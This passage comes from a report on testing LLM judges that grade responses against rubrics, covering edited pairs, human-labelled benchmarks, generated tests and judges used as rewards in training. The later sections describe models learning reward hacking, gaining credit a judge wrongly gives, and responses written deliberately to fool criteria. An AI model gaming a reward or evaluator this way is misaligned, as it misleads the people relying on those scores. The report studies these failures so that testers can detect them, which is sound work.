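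The problem is more realistic when the key is right but the facts have changed since the judge's training. The FreshQA dataset labels questions by how quickly their answers change. Judges lost little accuracy on the fast-changing questions and more on those whose answers never change. This suggests that an updated key will reduce accuracy less than the averages imply, although the false keys for the fast-changing questions were still artificial.

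When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before grading, its loss on SciQ rose from 49 to 66 points with the random keys and fell from 22 to 18 with the plausible ones. The reasoning seems to have helped it compare an answer with a plausible key, but also given it more opportunity to reject an absurd key. A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced the loss on the random keys to 34 points.

The researchers reply that a judge's job is to apply the key it receives, however odd. That describes the task correctly, and GPT-5's results show that a model can do it. But a tester who wants to predict how a judge will behave in practice should give more weight to the plausible keys, because a judge that fails only on absurd ones may still be usable.

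Reversed criteria raise the same concern. HealthBench criteria describe what doctors want in a response, so many of their opposites will describe bad medical advice. A judge may resist passing a response that meets a reversed criterion by recommending something harmful, as GPT-4o resisted passing a wrong answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* has no control that distinguishes this resistance from a failure to read the criterion.

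The strict and lenient policies avoid most of this difficulty because an organisation could reasonably adopt either one. The nurse criterion allows a similar test with the sentence "In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts may have caused more errors." The sentence fails if the criterion prohibits any suggestion of a cause unless the study assigned people at random, but passes if the criterion allows a cause that the summary calls only possible. Either rule would be sensible for a medical editor, whereas reversing the criterion would require the summary to claim something the survey can't show.

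### Which edits judges catch

Judges seem to catch more errors when the prompt contains text to check them against. With the simple prompt in the 2024 test, GPT-4-Turbo caught 83% of the numbers miscopied from a question but only 41% of the numbers changed in a factual answer. Both edits may change a single digit, but only the miscopied number can be checked against the prompt. When Doddapaneni and colleagues supplied the original answer as a reference, the share of damaged factual answers that GPT-4-Turbo caught rose from 46% to 89%. Part of the rise came from a stricter count, which treated any score below full marks as a detection. By that count, GPT-4-Turbo also marked down 37% of the harmless versions. The experiments with false answer keys show that reference text helps only to a point, since a judge may not use text that contradicts what it learned in training.

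Missing material is often harder to notice than wrong material. GPT-4-Turbo with a rubric caught only 1 of 69 removed facts, and Chen and colleagues found that judges missed removed hedges more often than any other edit. But absence can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the newer test caught deleted conditions more often than added intensifiers such as "substantially".

Detection also depends on how much an edit damages the answer. GPT-4-Turbo missed nearly half of the answers in which one fact was reversed, while the graders in *RubricRobustness* reliably marked down answers with reversed meanings. These results are compatible because reversing many sentences does far more damage than reversing one. For minimal edits, the detection rate will usually be closer to GPT-4-Turbo's.

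But the number of words an edit changes is a poor predictor of how hard the edit is to catch. In Chen and colleagues' results, strengthening a quantifier changed sentence length by only 3.2% and was one of the two easiest edits to catch, while widening the population changed it by 7.0% and was harder to catch.

These differences mean that the choice of edits can largely determine a judge's result. For the same criterion, the seven judges' average sensitivity would have been 44.5% in a test made only of strengthened quantifiers and 21% in one made only of removed hedges. A tester should therefore report results for each kind of edit and choose a mix that resembles the violations expected in the judge's real use.

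Anyone using a stronger judge will also need new measurements. The 2024 judges are out of date, and Chen and colleagues tested small, inexpensive models. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-sol show that larger models can follow an altered standard much more consistently, but neither model was included in the test with removed hedges.

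## Do the tests agree with human labels on ordinary responses?

All of those results come from responses or criteria that researchers altered. In use, a judge grades unedited responses, and testers usually validate it by counting how often its labels match people's on a sample of them. The people label each response without seeing the judge's verdict. Unlike a set of edited pairs, such a sample contains real failures, in the proportions that the system produces them.

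A sample of ordinary responses may contain hardly any failures. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers ran a checker on 587 unmodified runs of clinical agents that a benchmark's own grader had accepted, and it flagged 9 (1.5%). At that rate, collecting the 29 failures needed to show a detection rate above 90% would take about 1,900 runs. All nine flagged runs also had the same fault: the agent rightly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. A tester relying on such runs would learn only how the judge handles one kind of mistake. To get around this, the researchers injected faults into other runs, and a majority of their judges caught 87% of them.

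Overall agreement can also hide a weak criterion. A judge that is right about nine easy criteria and useless on the tenth will still agree with people most of the time. To find the weak criterion, people have to label each one separately.

### Benchmarks with a label for each criterion

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used a small model's answers to 141 instructions, because stronger models would have met nearly every requirement. People labelled each answer "yes", "partial" or "no" on each of its criteria. One instruction asked for two sentences without the letter "e", and the model's second sentence, "A fox hops near a lone tree", is grammatical but contains four.

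Of the 653 labels, 555 were "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". The table shows results for some of the judges and for an imaginary judge that always answers "yes".

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 52.9% |
| *Always "yes"* | *85.0%* | *30.6%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 61.6% |
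| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 44.1% |

Only three of the eleven judge configurations were more accurate than always answering "yes", and the best beat it by less than a point. Every judge beat that baseline on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest macro-F1, although it was less accurate than a model with 4 billion parameters.

All the judges that the researchers examined in detail did worst on "partial", and they marked partly met criteria "yes" more often than "partial". The "partial" label has only 33 cases but counts for a third of the macro-F1 score, so the low scores don't mean that the judges missed most clear violations.

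*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced a larger benchmark, RuVerBench, with 2,458 human-labelled pairs of a response and a criterion. About two-thirds of the pairs use research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The rest use records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators labelled every pair independently and agreed on 90.4% of the labels. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

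In the coding records, 698 labels are passes and 145 are fails, so a judge that passed everything would be 83% accurate. The benchmark therefore scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good responses that the judge passes and the share of violations that it fails. In this report's terms, balanced accuracy is (1 − *F* + *D*)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives *D* − *F*. Because *D* − *F* is usually close to the test pass rate on pairs, the benchmark's results are easy to compare with those of a paired test.

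| Judge | Research reports | Coding records | Coding: tool use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% | – |

GPT-5.4's 89.4% on coding records corresponds to a *D* − *F* of about 79 points, while Qwen's 64.7% on tool use corresponds to only 29. The best judges score close to the human annotators, and slightly above them on research reports. The comparison favours the humans, because any answer that both groups of annotators gave became the official one.

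These judges did far better than those in the previous section, which missed most of the edits. The tasks differ too much to say why, and the violations probably differ too. It may be easier for a judge to fail a research report that leaves out a required comparison than a sentence that has lost the word "may".

The researchers found two common patterns in the strongest judges' mistakes. Some judges accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, as in *MCJudgeBench*. Others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. The kind of mistake a judge made depended on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient with research reports, where it accepted incomplete reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be lenient with coding records and strict with research reports.

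The mistakes also depended heavily on the judge. On average, the errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If certain criteria were too hard for any model, the overlap should have been much larger.

A benchmark like this measures how well judges enforce kinds of criteria, such as those about tool use. It has too few examples of any single criterion to estimate a separate rate for it. Even each kind has few examples. The 145 violations in coding records are spread over four categories, about 36 each, and a judge that caught 29 of 36 would have a 95% interval from 65% to 90%. The results can help someone pick a judge to try first, but they can't establish that the judge will enforce a specific criterion such as "causal claims must match the study's design".

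### Judges that find nearly everything brief

Judges and people disagreed much more about brevity. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had a model write 24 explanations of why a program failed a test. Twelve people with a background in software engineering and three LLM judges passed or failed each explanation on four criteria. The table shows the average of the three judges' figures.

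| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges can stand in for people on the first three criteria but need calibration on brevity. They are clearly right about brevity, since one of the judges, Grok 4.1 Fast, called 99.3% of the explanations brief.

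The first half is doubtful. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time on the four criteria, because that is how often people passed them. On every criterion, that is higher than the three judges' average agreement. Also, none of the 24 explanations got more fails than passes on any of the first three criteria. We can infer this because, on each of those criteria, the average share of voters on the larger side equals the overall pass rate, which is possible only if passes were never in the minority. High agreement on those criteria therefore can't tell us whether the judges would catch an explanation that most people would fail.

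A paired test would add what the sample lacks. A tester could take an explanation that everyone accepts, change the line of code it blames, and see whether the judge notices. Researchers have only begun to study whether the result would also hold for explanations that were wrong without being edited.

### Fixed recipes and generated ones

Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness at RAND to generate tests automatically for any judge. Its fixed list of methods includes the label-changing rewrites and harmless control edits described earlier, as well as resubmitting the response unchanged. For graded scales, the harness also writes new responses meant to earn each grade.

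The experiment used four judges and about 10 to 16 examples per test. In two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges decide whether a response is harmful, and in PERSUADE they grade a school essay from 1 to 6. The table shows how often they gave the expected answer, averaged over the four judges.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the correct label | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |
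| Change the layout (three versions) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Resubmit unchanged | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |

The low scores in the first row fit the earlier finding that judges miss many edits that should change their verdict. But if a judge gets 5 out of 10 right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 24% to 76%, so the table is weak evidence about any one judge.

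Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do. That is hard to accept for PERSUADE, where judges gave the expected grade to only 37.5% of unchanged essays (last row), which is within the range for the layout tests. The judges apparently graded these essays unreliably whatever the spacing.

On transcripts of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm on the 16 transcripts without violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and raised 4. Testers need both figures because the two judges have the same overall accuracy (81%) but would suit different uses. The samples are again too small to be confident that the difference between the judges is real.

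Since no fixed list of edits suits every criterion, Ludwick and Hsiao designed SANE to work out the recipes for each judge. An AI agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some typical inputs. It lists the abilities the judge needs, then applies six general requirements to each. One requirement is that adding more of a fault must not improve the score. The agent derives recipes from the resulting requirements and writes test cases from each recipe.

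They then ask three questions about every case. Does the recipe fit the criterion? Does the new text carry out the recipe? And does the expected result follow for this particular text? Three calls to GPT-5.2 vote on each answer. If *A*, *Z* and *I* stand for "yes" to the three questions, the share of valid cases is

Pr(*A*) × Pr(*Z* | *A*) × Pr(*I* | *A*, *Z*)

where each probability after the first covers only the cases that passed the earlier checks. Ludwick and Hsiao ran both systems with the same model, Claude Opus 5, for judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity.

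| Check | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe fits the criterion | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Text carries out the recipe | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| Expected result follows | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| All three | 56.8% | 60.6% |

About four in ten potential cases failed a check in each system, even with a strong model writing them. SANE's recipes fitted the criteria more often but were harder to carry out. Its advantage was that it produced 108 different recipes that fitted, compared with 7 from the harness. SANE found faults in all five judges, whereas the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

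No person checked the cases, and voting can't correct a mistake that GPT-5.2 makes every time, so the true share of valid cases may be lower.

Some of SANE's tests are also easier to pass than a test that uses a failing version. In one toxicity test, the original text describes a neighbourhood energy programme, and the altered one adds that the local association functions at about the level of a daycare room. The judge passes if its toxicity score doesn't drop by more than a small tolerance, so a judge that misses the insult and gives both texts the same score still passes. Other recipes may catch this failure, but SANE's pass rate doesn't measure how often a judge detects a flaw.

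### What a ranking of eleven judges supports

Ludwick and Hsiao also compared their tests with human labels. They measured 11 models as judges of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source, in two ways. The first was how well each model's scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a set of 777 human-labeled examples. The second was the model's pass rate on the generated tests, with 165 cases from SANE and 55 from the harness.

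They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *n* is the number of judges and *d* is the difference between a judge's places in the two rankings. SANE's ranking had a correlation of 0.852 with the human-labelled one, and the harness's had 0.100. In places, this means that a judge's position under SANE was typically off by about 1.7, and its position under the harness by about 4.2. Shuffling the judges at random would give about 4.5.

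SANE's result is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0015), so automatically generated tests can help identify which models judge faithfulness better, even though nobody labeled the tests. The strength of the relationship is much less certain. With 11 judges, the approximate 95% interval is 0.43 to 0.97 for SANE and −0.53 to 0.66 for the harness.

The harness also had a third as many test cases, which makes its pass rates noisier and its ranking less accurate even if its recipes are equally good. Ludwick and Hsiao report that judges of quite different quality had similar, high pass rates on it. More cases might have separated the judges, or the recipes may be too easy.

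A ranking also can't show whether any of the judges is good enough. A test could rank eleven judges perfectly even if each caught only 20% to 40% of unfaithful summaries, which is too few to enforce the criterion. Nor can we conclude that a judge that misses an edited violation will miss a similar natural one, because Ludwick and Hsiao compared models, not individual cases. The order could partly reflect general ability. If stronger models do better at most tasks, a test unrelated to faithfulness might rank them similarly, so it would help to know how well such a test predicts the FaithBench order.

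The result may not carry over to other tasks either. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, made a similar comparison for automatic measures of text quality, most of them simpler than an LLM judge. They had a model damage good texts to different degrees, ranked the measures by how well they tracked the damage, and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. The correlation was above 0.9 for some sets of questions and answers, but between 0.28 and 0.49 for translation from English to Czech. For summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model damaged the texts and the prompt it was given. The correlation of 0.852 comes from one task and one generating model, so it could be at the high end of a similar range.

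The choice of which labels to treat as correct can also change which judge ranks first. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of AI agents' tool use with a program that checks the agent's calls against a known solution. When the judges could see that solution, QwQ-32B agreed best with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with people. The top judge differed even though the program and the people agreed on 92.7% of labels in a sample of 120 records.

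### Edited failures and natural ones

A more direct comparison gives the same judge both edited and natural failures of the same criterion. Mahmud (2026) came close to this in *RTLReviewBench*, using code that describes computer hardware. The judges read a specification and one piece of code, and decided whether the code was correct. The labels came from simulation rather than from people. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and a mutant in which a single operator had been changed.

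Twelve judges together gave 504 verdicts on code with real bugs and 504 on mutants. They missed real bugs 28 times (5.6%) and mutants 9 times (1.8%), a difference too large to put down to chance. Ten of the twelve judges missed more real bugs than mutants. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutation changes one visible token, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

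In this case, the judges' miss rate on edited failures was about a third of their real miss rate. The false alarm rate hardly differed, at 22% in one set and 21% in the other, because both sets used the same correct code. This suggests that a false alarm rate measured on unedited references is likely to be closer to the rate in actual use than a detection rate measured on edited failures.

The full benchmark contains 114 pairs, most of them with natural bugs. The test pass rate ranged from 94.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 36.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct code, so it got only 40.4% of pairs right. These judges erred by rejecting correct code, whereas the judges in Porbeck and colleagues' study passed nearly everything.

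Natural failures also need checking. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" code was equivalent to the correct version and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the judges had seemed to miss, and Mahmud removed them before making the comparison.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers by language models told to write like students. Experts graded both sets by the same procedure. The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the expert's by at least two points.

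| Judge | Model-written answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four did worse on the students' answers. Ambiguous marking rules don't explain such large errors, since a second expert who regraded 50 of the students' answers was never two points away from the first. Mistakes in transcribing the students' handwriting could explain some of the gap, though the researchers corrected the software's transcripts. The model-written answers were also written from scratch, whereas a small edit to a real student's answer would keep most of what makes it unusual. The study is therefore stronger evidence against tests that a model writes from scratch than against minimal pairs.

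Peer review shows a similar gap. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, and every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. The study also asked people whether 50 of the contradictions read naturally.

Text can read naturally without resembling the errors that people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 83.7% of the model-written programs for students' work and rated the errors in them as more plausible than real students' errors. But wrong conditions and wrong boundaries made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the real students' programs fitted none of the named categories. The model had written textbook mistakes, which people recognise easily and LLM judges may too.

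Edited failures aren't always easier than natural ones. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared 13 models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic conflicts in retrieved material. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers were clearly less faithful on the synthetic conflicts. The study is weak evidence about judges because the models were answering questions, not judging, and there were only 27 natural conflicts. But a very small edit could plausibly be harder to spot than an ordinary violation. For example, a careless writer may claim a cause three times in a summary of the nurse survey, while the edited failing version contains only one such claim.

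On the evidence so far, a detection rate from edited pairs is probably too high, and it remains unconfirmed on natural failures. Edited pairs can still rule out a judge that misses plain violations, whatever natural violations look like. Any judge that passes still needs to be tested on real failures. Twenty of these, collected over time from complaints or spot checks, would be enough to reveal a large gap between the two detection rates.

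### Criteria on which people disagree

People disagree about brevity, so we can't assume that each response has a correct label for it, as every comparison so far has done. In Porbeck and colleagues' study, the twelve people didn't agree unanimously about the brevity of any of the 24 explanations. A judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual people only 66.7% of the time, so the judges' 57.9% should be compared with that ceiling rather than with 100%.

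Careful raters can disagree in this way too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples of items with several defensible ratings, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. The examples cover toxicity and helpfulness, and even factuality and relevance.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how often human raters disagree in three collections that researchers use to validate judges of software documents and code. Six people rated messages describing program changes on a scale from 0 to 4, and on nearly half of the messages, their ratings of the same quality spanned at least two points. Nine students who rated the readability of code had an overall agreement of 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Validation studies usually treat the median of such ratings as the truth.

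This can make a judge look better than people on the items that people find hardest. One reason is that the studies compare the judge with the median rating but compare people with each other, and the median is steadier than any one person's rating. He and colleagues make the comparison fairer by holding out one person at a time and comparing that person with the median of the rest. Another reason is that an item counts as disputed because these particular people disagreed about it, so they are bound to score badly on it, while the judge's ratings played no part in selecting it. To test for this selection effect, the researchers put a held-out person in the judge's place. On disputed summaries of code, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

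Across all items, the best judge in each original study agreed with the pooled ratings less than a held-out person did. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

RuVerBench avoided the problem by removing criteria that depend on taste or that nobody could verify from the material supplied, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable. Removing such criteria makes the labels dependable, but it also means the high scores on the benchmark apply to criteria that people can settle.

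This difficulty is worse for a paired test, because people have to agree on the labels for both versions. Suppose the criterion is "the explanation is brief", and the tester pads a 90-word explanation to 150 words. Some readers will pass both versions and others will fail both, so a judge that gives both the same verdict isn't clearly wrong.

The tester could instead use extreme pairs, such as 30 words against 600, to catch a useless judge, because people would agree about those. But a perfect score on extreme pairs predicts very little about how the judge will handle explanations between the extremes, where people disagree. Most ordinary explanations fall in that range if they are like the 24 in Porbeck and colleagues' study.

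For borderline cases, the tester can have several people label both versions separately and measure how often each person passes the first and fails the second. If people do this on 60% of the pairs on average, a judge that also does it on 60% is about as sensitive to the edit as they are, and a judge that does it on 95% applies a stricter standard than most of them would. Neither figure is a detection rate, because there is no agreed set of violations to detect.

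## When a model is trained against the judge

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, the judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. The judge's mistakes therefore shape what the model learns to write. As the model changes, its responses can also become less like the examples used to test the judge before training.

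### From verdicts to a reward

The usual method, as Shan and Shao (2026) describe it in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is to score a response on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that always gives a reward between 0 and 1. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and the verdict *g*ₖ is 1 when the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

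*R* = [Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)] / Σ |*w*ₖ|

Σ₊ sums over the criteria that describe something desirable, which have positive weights, and Σ₋ sums over those that describe a fault, which have negative weights.

Suppose a rubric for the nurse summaries gives a weight of 5 to "causal claims must match the study's design" and a combined weight of 5 to all the other criteria. A summary that says longer shifts "caused" errors, but is otherwise perfect, should score 0.5. If the judge misses the violation, the summary scores 1.

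Many developers then use a training method called GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Given four summaries, two that say "associated" and two that say "caused", a correct judge gives rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the judge misses one of the violations, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the summary with the missed violation gets the same advantage as the two good ones, about +0.58. If it misses both, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from this prompt. So a judge that never enforces a criterion doesn't by itself teach the model to break it. But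 if overclaiming also raises the score on another criterion, such as "gives a clear conclusion", no penalty will offset that gain.

### Why a fixed test goes out of date

Suppose 100 of a model's first 1,000 responses violate a criterion, and the judge catches 95 of them. Training then discourages the kinds of violation the judge catches. If a later 1,000 responses contain only 10 violations of those kinds and 5 of the kind it misses, its detection rate has fallen from 95% to 67%, even though the judge hasn't changed and still misses 5 violations. If the missed kind has instead grown to 50, because it receives full reward, the detection rate is 17%.

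False alarms affect the model too. A judge that fails every sentence containing "caused" would teach the model to avoid the word, even when summarising a randomised trial. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, an arithmetic checker that rejected every answer in English, and one of their models learned to answer in Chinese.

Few studies have measured how a judge's error rates change during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, found that almost all published rates come from fixed sets of responses. It does cite one case in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That experiment compared different models instead of following one through training, so it is only indirect evidence that error rates change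 during training.

### Following the wrong credits

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the errors during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, and kept everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses but did not influence the training.

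Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They counted a new pass as a wrong credit if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new passes, by weight, that were wrong credits.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
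| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent new successes were wrong. Yet this judge might well have passed a test beforehand. Before training, it wrongly passed 10.3% of all the medical criteria it graded. Because the untrained model failed roughly three-quarters of its criteria, the judge was catching about 86% of violations.

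The exploitation rate could rise without any increase in wrong credits. Once a model stops improving, genuine new passes become rare, and the remaining new passes are mostly random changes in the judge's verdicts. But random changes wouldn't keep raising the total reward, and with the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off.

HealthBench gives a more independent check, since doctors wrote its rubrics and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The untrained model scored 0.214. When trained against the weaker judge, it rose to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. When trained against the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. By the end, training against the weaker judge had improved the score about 60% as much as training against the stronger one.

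Larger models had the same problem. In medical runs with the weaker judge, the exploitation rate for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

The panel isn't a perfect reference either. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "wrong" credits may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored only about 4 to 6 macro-F1 points below GPT-OSS-120B on the same set, but it produced about seven times as many wrong credits in training.

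### Three kinds of error to add to a test

To find out why the judges gave wrong credits, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of the 53,447 cases in one sentence, without mentioning its subject. They grouped the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement.
- In 34.6%, it credited something that the response only implied, or a claim without its required explanation or qualification.
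- In 29.4%, it accepted a related claim, or one that was merely on the same topic.

These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, and they hardly changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign of general weaknesses in how models check rubrics. However, a model sorting short, abstract descriptions may tend to produce similar proportions whatever it receives. Still, the first kind matches a mistake already found in other judges using human labels: they often accepted criteria that were only partly met.

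Every judge had a written instruction in the grading prompt to pass a criterion with several parts only if the response met every part. Even so, responses that missed one of two required parts were the largest category of wrongly given credit, at 32.9%.

Each kind of error suggests a failing version that a tester might not otherwise think of. Here are examples for three other criteria that a rubric for the nurse summaries might contain:

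| Criterion | Reference | Failing version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the type of study and the number of participants | In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts were associated with more errors. | In this study of 412 nurses, longer shifts were associated with more errors. |
| States that the study can't establish a cause | Longer shifts were associated with more errors, but the survey can't show that they caused them. | Longer shifts were associated with more errors, and the researchers now plan a trial to look for a cause. |
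| Reports the link between shift length and errors | In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts were associated with more errors. | In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts were associated with more fatigue. |

The first failing version of the summary gives the number but not the type of study. The second never states that the cause is still unknown, though a reader could guess it. The third reports a plausible finding about the wrong outcome.

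These pairs need control edits as well. For the second criterion, "but the survey leaves the cause unproven" should still pass.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, even the medical model trained with the stronger judge beat the untrained one only when the panel used the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

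The trained model's responses were nearly three times as long. On seven-point scales, they gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content.

The instructions for judging without a rubric may partly explain the size of the reversal. The panel was told to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. On HealthBench's prompts, overall quality fell much less, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But a paired test can't detect this problem, because the judge mostly enforced each criterion.

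Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its responses, and measure how likely the same model is to write them without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no sign that the runs with the weaker judge should stop.

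### Measuring how easily a criterion is exploited

A tester can also look for exploitable criteria before training begins. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write 500 responses per criterion, each intended to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A second model scored each response from 0 to 10. A third, which did not see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring response was genuine or exploited the criterion. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all responses that scored at least 7 and that the third model called exploits.

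The Verified Fool Rate's denominator includes attempts that never violated the criterion, so subtracting the rate from 100% doesn't give the judge's detection rate. If 400 of 500 attempts are violations and 232 of them fool the judge, the Verified Fool Rate is 232/500, or 46.4%, but the judge has missed 232/400, or 58%, of the violations.

Roy and colleagues derived sets of 20 general criteria from people's choices between pairs of responses. The average Verified Fool Rate was 46.4%. They then gave a model examples of the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts and asked it to rewrite the criteria. The model could state when a criterion applies, say what shouldn't earn credit, cap the score when something essential is missing, split a criterion into parts, or replace an abstract term with something observable. Each criterion had to stay within 150 words. The researchers kept a rewrite only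 if, on separate development data, it lowered the Verified Fool Rate without reducing agreement between judges.

After this, the rate was 36.0%. Agreement between three judges, measured by Krippendorff's *α* (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), fell from 0.531 to 0.519. The judge's accuracy in predicting people's preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%.

The rewritten sets had 18 criteria instead of 20, so part of the improvement may come from dropping two bad criteria. But even if every attempt on those two had succeeded, removing them would have lowered the average only to 40.4%, so at least 4 of the 10 points must come from the rewriting.

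Roy and colleagues made the same measurements on criteria produced by five other methods (AgentEval, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric), and the results show why agreement can't replace this test.

| Criteria | Agreement between judges (*α*) | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, rewritten | 0.519 | 36.0% |
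| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, rewritten with no limit on agreement | 0.488 | 29.9% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% |
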